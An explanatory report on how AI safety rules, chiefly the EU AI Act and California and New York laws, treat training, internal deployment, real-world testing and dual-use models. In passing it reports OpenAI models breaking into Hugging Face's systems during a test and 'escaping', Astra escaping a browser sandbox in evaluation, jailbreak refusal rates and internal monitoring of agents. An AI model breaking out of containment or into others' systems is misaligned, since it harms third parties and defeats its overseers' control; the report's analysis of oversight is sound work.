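# How AI safety rules treat testing, deployment and dual-use contexts differently

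## The stages and uses that AI safety rules distinguish

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and company policies that aim to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. Most apply only after a particular event, such as the first sale or a worrying test result, or when a model is used for a particular purpose, such as deciding who gets credit. The same model can therefore face strict duties in one setting and almost none in another. The European Union's AI Act, the state laws of California and New York, and the policies that AI companies write for themselves all work this way, though they differ in which events and uses trigger duties. Lawmakers took much of this design from product safety law.

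### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, a model that the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, went through every stage that the rules distinguish. In July, while Astra was still in training, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

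Evaluation then changed OpenAI's obligations under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's Critical level of cyber skill if it can either find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at that level. The company already required monitoring of training and evaluation runs in which models of this class used tools, and it now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. The new requirement followed from a change in OpenAI's assessment, not necessarily in the model. Later tests supported that assessment when Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI's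 *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

OpenAI also used Astra internally as a coding agent. The framework required safeguards even for this use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Staff encrypted the saved copies of the model, and a monitoring system paged people who could stop a job. Before internal use, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. OpenAI restricted use of the model for a period before widening access inside the company.

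OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme, Daybreak Blue. The general release came on 3 September with stronger refusals. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published cyber scores are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary user can get from it, although the underlying model has the same skill in both configurations.

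Legal duties also depend on the stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it makes a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) available to a third party. While a developer uses a model only in-house, it gives the state confidential quarterly summaries of its risk assessments, and the public gets no report on the model.

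### What the terms mean

Training gives a model its abilities and can continue after people have begun to use the model. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. External deployment makes the model available to people outside the company that built it. It may be a limited release to chosen users or a public release to anyone who signs up. Some laws also recognise real-world testing, a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. In the EU AI Act, "placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the Union, and "putting into service" means supplying a system for first use by a customer or for the provider's own use.

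Internal deployment is harder to define. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper add that the system must be doing useful work, which excludes systems still in development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively". They count any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it too. Under the exclusive definition, Astra stopped being an internal deployment when outsiders got access, even if it went on writing the same code for OpenAI. The exclusive definition is the common one in the literature, and it suits discussions of what happens before release. Charnock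 and colleagues' definition is better when the concern is what a model can access inside the company.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what a model will do for a user. Models used inside a company often have fewer of them. Researchers may work with a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests that lacks the refusals of the released version. Evaluators have a good reason to want one, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. As a result, the most permissive version of a model may run at a stage that release-based rules do not cover.

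A trigger is the event or fact that makes a duty apply. The most familiar is release, but others include the amount of computation used to train a model, a test score (as with Astra on 7 August) and the purpose a system serves. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how the AI Act uses more than one trigger. The Act classifies a system as high-risk by its intended use, such as education or credit scoring, but it classifies the most powerful general-purpose models by their capabilities and potential impact, before anyone knows how they will be used. Each trigger has a weakness. Anybody can see a public release, but by then the model may have been in use for months. A test score tracks the danger more closely, but the developer usually runs the test.

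### The two senses of dual use

In export control, "dual use" means fit for both civilian and military use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days before. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the order was an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use the models, and it reportedly relied on controls meant for military-intelligence customers. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with added safeguards, while Mythos remained open only to approved American institutions.

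The term "dual-use" can also mean suitable for both beneficial and harmful uses, whoever the user is. Mondaq gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill with complex software lets it find security flaws. A maintainer can use that skill to repair a program, and a criminal can use it to break in. Anthropic therefore restricted access to vetted partners.

The distinction between military and civilian use is separate from the distinction between helpful and harmful use. Few people would call it misuse if an army used a model to schedule lorry repairs, while a ransomware gang's use is harmful but civilian. A rule on military use can depend on the customer or the stated purpose. But developers often can't tell helpful from harmful use by the request alone, because a maintainer and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing, so they rely on vetting users and monitoring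 what they do.

### Why duties begin at the market

Product law is designed for goods such as toasters. A toaster poses little risk until someone uses it at home, and the person most at risk is the buyer. The maker can test a finished design, then sell thousands of identical copies. It therefore makes sense to check the product just before sale. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, cites crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as rules of this kind. According to Kwon and Casper, such rules rest on the assumptions that development and deployment are separate periods and that the risk comes from use outside the company, and so obligations should begin at market entry.

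The logic still holds fairly well where AI is one part of an ordinary product. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the AI Act has a category for systems that serve as safety components in goods already under EU product law, such as medical devices. The logic fits frontier models badly because developers can put them to use before release. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment is upstream of every later release, because a model that writes research code can help to design the next model.

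METR listed what can go wrong in the meantime: thieves can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), employees can misuse the model, and the model itself can pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly during training. A test just before release does little about any of these. METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than deployment, because a company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

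Whether safety rules should apply before release depends largely on how far the harm can travel. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* compares internal deployment to General Motors letting employees drive overpowered trucks in a sealed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication it was more like an aircraft on a test flight that falls on people who never boarded it. If the arena is the right comparison, rules can wait until a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence for the aircraft comparison. Other industries are already regulated before that point. Drug companies must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. METR called pre-release tests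 of AI models probably necessary, though insufficient on their own.

There are still good reasons to regulate research more lightly. Experiments change from day to day, and assessing each version could take more effort than the results justify. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line would burden legitimate research and might discourage useful experiments, and they accept that companies have real trade secrets to protect. Some safety research also needs dangerous material, including models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave. OpenAI's August controls show how safeguards can burden research. The company estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitored, and a significant number of jobs were paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work was also delayed, though OpenAI gave it priority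 in the move. These reasons for lighter rules are strongest for experiments in a contained setting and weaker for a model that does a company's daily work under the name of research.

### Four ways past a rule

Early writing on internal deployment treated it as ungoverned. METR's post asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and three months later Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation group Apollo Research, wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. By the end of 2025 California and New York had both passed laws that explicitly mention internal use, so governance is no longer absent. A capability can still get past the existing rules in four ways, and each needs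 a different fix.

A rule's text may exclude systems that are used only inside the company that developed them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying systems that fail to comply would therefore not apply to a system that stays in the developer's custody, however capable it is. Developers of such systems would still have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* surveys bipartisan proposals that have yet to become law, so mandatory federal rules are still some way off. An exclusion can be an oversight or a deliberate choice, but either way only a change to the text removes it.

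The text may also be unclear. California and New York require large developers to review their safety measures before they use a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how far the company relies on the results. In Europe, there is a dispute over whether the AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies use only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume they are out of scope. A regulator's guidance or a court ruling could settle such questions without a new statute, but until then each company acts on its own lawyers' reading.

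A rule can clearly cover a capability and still let the company judge its own compliance. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show they meet the AI Act, lets them define their own risk tiers and their own criteria for accepting risk. California lets a developer decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single adjustment was large enough to count. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that the state laws also set no minimum standard for the safety practices companies must describe. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, which may be a poor one. A company's judgement of its own compliance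 can still restrain it. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its own framework required it to, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered the news (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI also decided when Astra's safeguards had become good enough.

Finally, a company may have a duty that outsiders cannot see whether it meets. Customers, researchers and rivals can examine a released model, but not one used only inside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about their external releases. California's quarterly reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and the law gives the state no independent means of verifying them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies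 fought that provision and legislators dropped it. Kwon and Casper find that a regulator needs to know a model's training computation and abilities to establish that the law covers it, but often cannot demand those facts until it has done so. New York's law requires developers to register, which reveals who they are but not which models they run. Inspectors or auditors with access could get the missing facts, but they would still need a standard to hold the company to, because a company can write its California report to its own criteria.

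## The EU AI Act and models used only inside a company

A developer that never releases its model can still fall under the EU's AI Act, most clearly when staff in the Union use the model as part of a working tool. The Act probably doesn't cover a developer whose staff all work outside the Union and whose model produces nothing that anyone in the Union uses. Neither answer is certain because the Act, unlike California's law, does not mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo (2026) reviews the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, and leans towards coverage but calls the question open.

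The answer determines which duties a provider has. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for risk on a very large scale, its provider must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Informing outside companies is pointless if none of them has the model, but testing and security matter just as much before release. That period can be long. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

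### Placing on the market, own use and output

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market, put AI systems into service or place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever the providers are based. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service, defined in Article 3(11), applies only to systems and includes supply "for own use in the Union" for the system's intended purpose.

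The words "own use" are the best evidence that the Act covers models used only inside a company, and Kwon and Casper read them as an explicit reference to internal deployment. Pistillo argues from the Act's definitions that a developer puts a system into service when it gives the system to staff in an EU office. A provider can be a foreign company. The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word for making something available. The definition of an AI system contains no condition about who gives it input or uses its output, so an internal tool qualifies. A system's intended purpose is whatever use the provider intends, which can be use by its own engineers.

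A company can supply something to itself under the Act, because Article 3(11) treats own use as a kind of supply. The weaker premise is that the use takes place "in the Union", since Pistillo points out that it remains unclear how courts will read that phrase. An employee in Dublin who logs in to a server in California seems a clear enough case, but an employee in California whose work runs on a server in Frankfurt is harder to classify.

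Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the Union. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the definition does not limit the kind of use. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in Europe could be deployers of a coding agent built overseas. The subsidiary that employs them fits the definition better, since they use the agent under its authority.

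Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. Under Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that come before the Act's articles, outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Internal systems produce all of these, so a tool that runs only in the United States could bring its owner under the Act if a European office uses the results.

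### The exclusions for research and testing

Besides the exclusion for military and national security uses in Article 2(3), two exclusions could take an internal system back out of the Act. One, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but not real-world testing. This exclusion ends when somebody starts to use the system. Recital 25 confirms that a developer must comply once its research leads to a system in service.

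Kwon and Casper see a tension between Article 2(8) and the words "own use", because the boundary between exempt research and operational use is unclear. Pistillo answers that the provisions are compatible because Article 2(8) covers the time before internal deployment and Article 2(1) covers the time after it. This is right about the wording but doesn't help much with a real development process. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which says that the company deployed several snapshots of the model during late-stage training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that more staff adopted them over time. On Pistillo's reading, evaluation before deployment is exempt and internal use is not, but Anthropic used the same snapshots for both. Pistillo also leaves open whether the exclusion covers every stage of making a model, from early planning and the first large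 training run to later fine-tuning.

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act systems and models that a provider develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and the exemption can last as long as the system is in use. Pistillo reads this narrowly, so that science must be the only reason for both building and using the system. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps any other system that researchers use under the Act. Recital 109 is looser and would exempt people who "develop or use" a model for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that a recital cannot widen an exemption set by an article.

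The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research, and Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to tell them apart. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. It puts work to develop a product or scale up its production in a separate category. Pistillo takes from this that scale and purpose both matter. Training models to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour in a contained setting would probably count as scientific research. So would OpenAI's work on a model with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2, in which it forced most of the weights to zero to make the computations easier to follow. Work on using graphics chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, and so would work on a training method that fixes vulnerabilities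 in current systems, even though its aim is safety.

The comparison with chemicals is limited. A limit of one tonne has no obvious counterpart in computing, and Pistillo concedes that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection law defines scientific research more broadly, including applied and privately funded work, and a company could ask why the AI Act should be stricter. A test based on purpose is no easier to apply, because a study of a new way for models to learn may look like pure science until the developer bases its next product on it. Article 2(6) also refers to systems "or" models, and Pistillo thinks this could allow a developer to build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim the exclusion for the system.

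There are good reasons for these exclusions. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act defines an AI system very broadly and in terms that don't match how AI researchers use them. Academics can create a system in the legal sense by adding a user interface to a model or putting a demo on a website. Without some protection, they could face compliance work that makes sense only for a company with a product. Safety researchers who build models to misbehave can also contain the harm by keeping the experiment small. The EU's treaties commit the Union to strengthening its science and letting researchers and knowledge circulate freely. Under Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), researchers outside the Act are still expected to follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law.

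Objections to the exclusions are mostly about companies. Kwon and Casper quote scholars who say that the exemptions do not clearly leave out commercial research, so firms could escape the Act by "structuring work as R&D". Almost everything a frontier developer does is research in some sense, and its most capable model may be used mostly to help with that research. Pistillo's narrow reading of Article 2(6) answers much of this objection, because it would exempt a small model built to misbehave but not a general-purpose model that writes production code. Article 2(8) is harder to narrow, since every model goes through development and usually only the company knows when development turned into use.

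### When a model counts as placed on the market

The Act's rules for AI systems require little of a frontier developer. The strictest apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and a tool that writes software is not obviously one of them. The more demanding duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, but their wording favours the developer. Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who puts a system into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a company that keeps a model to itself never places it on the market. Article 3(63) supports this reading because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

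Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, treats this gap as one of three possible objections to coverage. Pistillo's 2026 chapter discusses the gap under the arguments for coverage instead, because it includes a reply to the objection based on Recital 97.

The reply starts from the fact that internal deployment at frontier developers usually involves general-purpose models, though there are exceptions such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures. A general-purpose model is of little use to its developer until it is part of a system with access to code, data and computing power. For example, Google DeepMind built its Gemini models into AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that has helped make their training more efficient. Under Recital 97, when a provider integrates its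 own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Putting into service includes a provider's own use of a system in the Union, so the duties on models apply from the moment the internal system starts work there.

The factual premises are strong, and a company can easily turn a model into a system if adding an interface is enough. A model that never became part of a system would stay outside the Act until release, but it would be of limited use to the company.

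The legal premise can be challenged because it relies on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot override the law's articles. Pistillo uses this limit against Recital 109, and a developer could use it against Recital 97. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, so the recital arguably adds a trigger that legislators did not enact. The counterargument is that the recital only explains what placing a model on the market means when people use the model through a system. Pistillo speculates that legislators may have seen no need for the extra words in the article. This seems the better view, since Recital 97 addresses the exact situation and contradicts nothing in the article, but a court could disagree.

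Recital 97 also contains an exception, which is a bigger difficulty. The duties on models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are unaffected. Pistillo quotes the exception only in a footnote, and the chapter's conclusion does not account for it. But anyone who relies on the recital to argue that the Act covers internal models has to accept the exception too. The duties would apply to a model that sorts job applications, because it affects people's rights, but not to one that books meeting rooms. The exception does not depend on how dangerous a model is, so a company could use its most capable model for a side project without the duties applying to that use.

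Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market" that does not need Recital 97. Article 3(10) requires supply for use in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. If the term has the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer that gives a model to its own European staff has placed it on the market. But this reading would leave almost no difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which legislators defined separately, with "own use" in only one of the definitions. Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive.

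If the Act excluded both internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate in-house tools that use weaker, specialised models but not those that use the strongest models. This anomaly is also a good reason not to exclude both. But most of it disappears if a developer accepts that the Act covers its internal systems and disputes only the duties on models.

Andrš took up the question in September 2026 in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens through internal deployment. She claims only that an unreleased model *may* come under the Act, and the Act's wording supports this well. It is less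 clear whether the Act would cover the model in the break-in, because OpenAI was evaluating its models at the time and Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model enters service. The answer would depend largely on whether OpenAI was also using the model for ordinary work.

### A coding model in Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose a company in San Francisco has a model that it doesn't plan to release. It builds the model into a coding agent, and engineers in its Dublin office use the agent every day to write training code for the model's successor.

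The agent is an AI system that the company has supplied for its own use in the Union, so the company has put it into service under Article 2(1)(a). The company's Irish subsidiary is a deployer under Article 2(1)(b). The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) does not apply, because the model has general uses and the engineers are developing a product. Article 2(8) exempts the work on the successor, which is still in development, but not the agent, which is already in use.

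The model inside the agent is difficult to classify. Under Recital 97, it counts as placed on the market unless the work is purely internal and not essential to any product or service. The company would argue that its engineers could write the code by hand and that the successor is not yet a product. A regulator would reply that the company intends to sell the successor and depends on the agent to build it. The extent of that dependence would be important evidence. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive said AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. It would be hard to call a model inessential if it were used that heavily.

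Now the company withdraws the agent from Dublin, and only engineers in San Francisco use it. The system no longer has a deployer in the Union and is no longer used there. But the duties on the model may still apply. Article 3(9) refers to the *first* making available, which the company cannot undo by closing an account, and according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the duties on general-purpose models apply throughout the model's lifecycle. The company would be in a stronger position if Dublin had never had access.

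Even then, Article 2(1)(c) might apply. If the San Francisco engineers send the agent's code to Dublin and staff there use it, people in the Union are using the system's output. Pistillo describes almost exactly this arrangement as one the Act could cover. The practical effect may be small, though, because the agent could come under the Act without the duties on the model necessarily following. Article 2(1)(c) is about systems, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market only when its provider markets the surrounding system or puts it into service. The Act defines both steps by reference to the Union.

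If no output reaches Europe, the Act does not cover the agent or its model under any of Pistillo's readings. Selling the successor in Europe would make the successor subject to the Act. Treating the successor as itself an output of the agent would stretch the word "output" far beyond the examples in Recital 12. If the model escaped and broke into a European server from California, that would not clearly bring it under the Act either, because nobody in the Union would be using its output in the ordinary sense. The engineers' location decides most of the legal outcome, even though the danger to Europe is much the same whether they work in Dublin or San Francisco.

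### The Code of Practice before release

It is easier to show that some duties begin before release when the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. The main source is the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

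Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, as Arnold & Porter explain. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The ability to automate AI research is one source of risk they must consider, so a signatory with a model like the one in Dublin would have to test for that ability if the Act covered the model.

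This seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the Act. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to read the duty as becoming enforceable when the model reaches the market but covering all of its development. A provider that ignored the risks during training could not later show that it had managed them throughout. On this reading, the duty never becomes enforceable against a developer that doesn't place its model on the market.

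According to Kwon and Casper, the Code requires only high-level policy documents for a model in internal use, and detailed assessments of its capabilities are due when the developer releases it externally. The main policy document, the Safety and Security Framework, describes how the company deals with risk in general. A Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model and, according to Christoph (2026) in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, includes the evaluation methods, the conditions under which testers attacked the model, how the company assessed systemic risks, and its procedures for reporting incidents.

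Model Reports are due when a model is placed on the market because the Code exists to help companies meet the Act's requirements, and under Recital 97 the requirements for models apply from that point. A detailed report on a model still in training could also soon be out of date. The drawback is that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, learns about internal use afterwards. Measure 7.1 requires a report to describe how the developer has used the model, including in developing or evaluating other models.

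A report on a released model could also reveal something about an unreleased one. Measure 7.3, which Pistillo quotes, requires the company to outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months and whether other AI models will help. If the Dublin agent were helping to improve a model already on sale, the report on that model should mention this help in general terms. A company with no model on the European market would not have to write such a report.

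In their account of the timing, Kwon and Casper assume that placing on the market means external release. If Recital 97 makes an internal model count as placed on the market, the Model Report should be due by the time the Dublin engineers start using the agent. The answer to the question of scope therefore also determines when the AI Office first receives detailed information about a model.

### The Commission's position

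The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models go further than the Act's articles. Pistillo points out that their examples of placing a model on the market include a model "used for internal processes", which supports the view that a company can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone else. The example makes most sense when read with the exception in Recital 97, since otherwise it would cover every model used internally, including the meeting-room model. The guidelines are good evidence of how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the EU's courts.

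Later statements have been less specific. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI in October 2026 and said that its rules cover the lifecycle of models. That is consistent with the guidelines, but it leaves open whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company, and the lifecycle matters only for models the Act covers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum in November on the automation of AI research, and that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. Neither the briefing nor the request commits the Commission to a view on unreleased models.

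If a case like the Dublin one arose, the AI Office would probably handle both the agent and the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that their own providers build on them.

The research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) may get official guidance. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission text, mentions requests for clearer advice on how they work in practice. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, the requests particularly concern pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. Advice on those subjects would help a hospital laboratory, but a frontier developer needs to know when a training snapshot that its engineers have started to rely on becomes a system in service.

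## Rules for testing AI in hospitals and on public roads

A test on real patients or in real traffic can hurt people before a product goes on sale. For this reason, the EU's AI Act exempts pre-market research but not real-world testing, and California requires companies to get a permit before they test a driverless car on a public road. The two regimes differ in how they decide that a test has begun and in how much the regulator learns during it.

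### Conditions for real-world testing in the EU

Under Article 3(57) of the AI Act, a real-world test is one run outside the laboratory to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided that the company meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. If it does not, a regulator could treat the test as an ordinary launch.

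Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems. The provider writes a plan that describes the test's objectives, methods and monitoring, and where, for how long and on whom it will run. The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, must approve the plan. If it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The provider also registers the test in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the required entry, which starts with a Union-wide identification number and contact details. Only the authorities and the Commission can read the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public.

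A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must be possible to reverse or disregard. A doctor can easily ignore a suggested diagnosis, but an action a machine has already taken is much harder to reverse.

Participants must give free and informed consent before taking part. Article 61, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, requires the provider to first explain the nature and objectives of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. Participants can also withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Recital 141, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies these guarantees by the possible consequences of testing for individuals. Law enforcement tests can go ahead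 without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, as long as the test does not harm the people involved.

These conditions are close to what a patient would expect of a drug trial. They do little to regulate tests of frontier models, because a developer would not normally need an approved plan to try out a coding agent on live computer systems.

### Sandboxes and the 2026 amendments

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which may include real-world tests. If the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaches of the Act, but the provider remains liable for any damage. The authority sees the system early, and the provider gets advice while changes are still easy to make. But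 providers join voluntarily, so authorities learn little from sandboxes about companies that prefer not to be supervised.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the scope for testing by extending Article 60 of the AI Act to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The article had previously applied only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. The extension matters for hospitals because most diagnostic software is a medical device. Existing rules on testing such products still apply, so a hospital trial may need clearance under more than one law.

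A separate provision, *Article 60a* (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu), lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in cars and aircraft but doesn't require them to. A state that allows these tests must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it and require a testing plan. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent, oversight and the time limit, but not the condition that outputs be reversible. This omission is realistic, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to turn in front of a lorry, but it removes a protection where errors are most dangerous. The consent requirement doesn't protect everyone at risk, because the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which probably includes a passenger but not a cyclist in the next lane.

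The Omnibus also simplified the paperwork by making the real-world testing plan part of the sandbox plan. The AI Office can now set up its own sandbox for systems it supervises, with priority for small firms. A frontier developer could test a new agent there, but the Omnibus doesn't require it to.

According to the explanatory page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the same law postponed the Act's main duties on high-risk systems by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products. Until those duties begin, an AI diagnostic tool on sale in Europe is mainly subject to medical-device law.

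### Hospital tests that look like laboratory work

The Act defines real-world testing but not "real-world conditions", and a developer might exploit that gap. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) describes several hypothetical ways to run a real-world test while claiming the exclusion for laboratory development.

In one scenario, a device in a hospital room records conversations between patients and doctors and streams them to the developer's laboratory, where a model makes predictions. The model's output never leaves the laboratory, so the developer could say that the test takes place there. If a regulator accepted this, the developer would not need an approved plan, registration, consent under Article 61 or an end date.

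Meszaros and colleagues argue that whether this counts as testing depends on the system's intended purpose. If the developer designed it for diagnosis, running it on live consultations may amount to testing it for that purpose, even if no doctor sees a prediction. If the device is there only to check the hardware or the data connection, the work may still count as development. This reading is sensible, but a developer could reply that Article 3(57) requires a test outside a laboratory and that only the microphone is outside. The developer could also run the same model on last month's recordings, which would look much more like ordinary laboratory work even though the model would make the same predictions.

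Silent tests also deserve some protection from strict rules. A prediction that no doctor reads cannot lead to the wrong treatment, and the developer learns how the model performs on real patients before anybody relies on it. If silent tests were as hard to arrange as open ones, some developers might skip them. The main risk to patients is loss of privacy, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the AI Act does. The developer would need a legal basis for processing the recordings and have to meet the GDPR's stricter conditions for health data. Medical-device rules on clinical studies might also apply if the test aims to measure how well a device performs on patients.

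In another case, a developer divides a diagnostic platform into three systems. It declares that it is testing the image-preparation model in the hospital and keeps the two diagnostic models in the laboratory, where they can still learn from hospital conditions through the declared model. The authority would approve a plan for the least risky part of the product without scrutinizing the diagnostic models, which are the most likely to harm someone. Patients would consent to a test of image processing without hearing about the diagnostic models.

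Splitting the platform for the trial is harder to defend than the silent device. If the developer runs the diagnostic models on current patients' images to see how well they diagnose, it is testing them for their intended purpose, however they are labelled in the plan. The GDPR would also be an obstacle, because a company that collects scans to test image preparation cannot freely reuse them for something else. Nor would the split change what medical-device law requires when the company sells the diagnostic function. Enforcement is the weak point, because an authority that has seen only the declared model may not know that the others exist.

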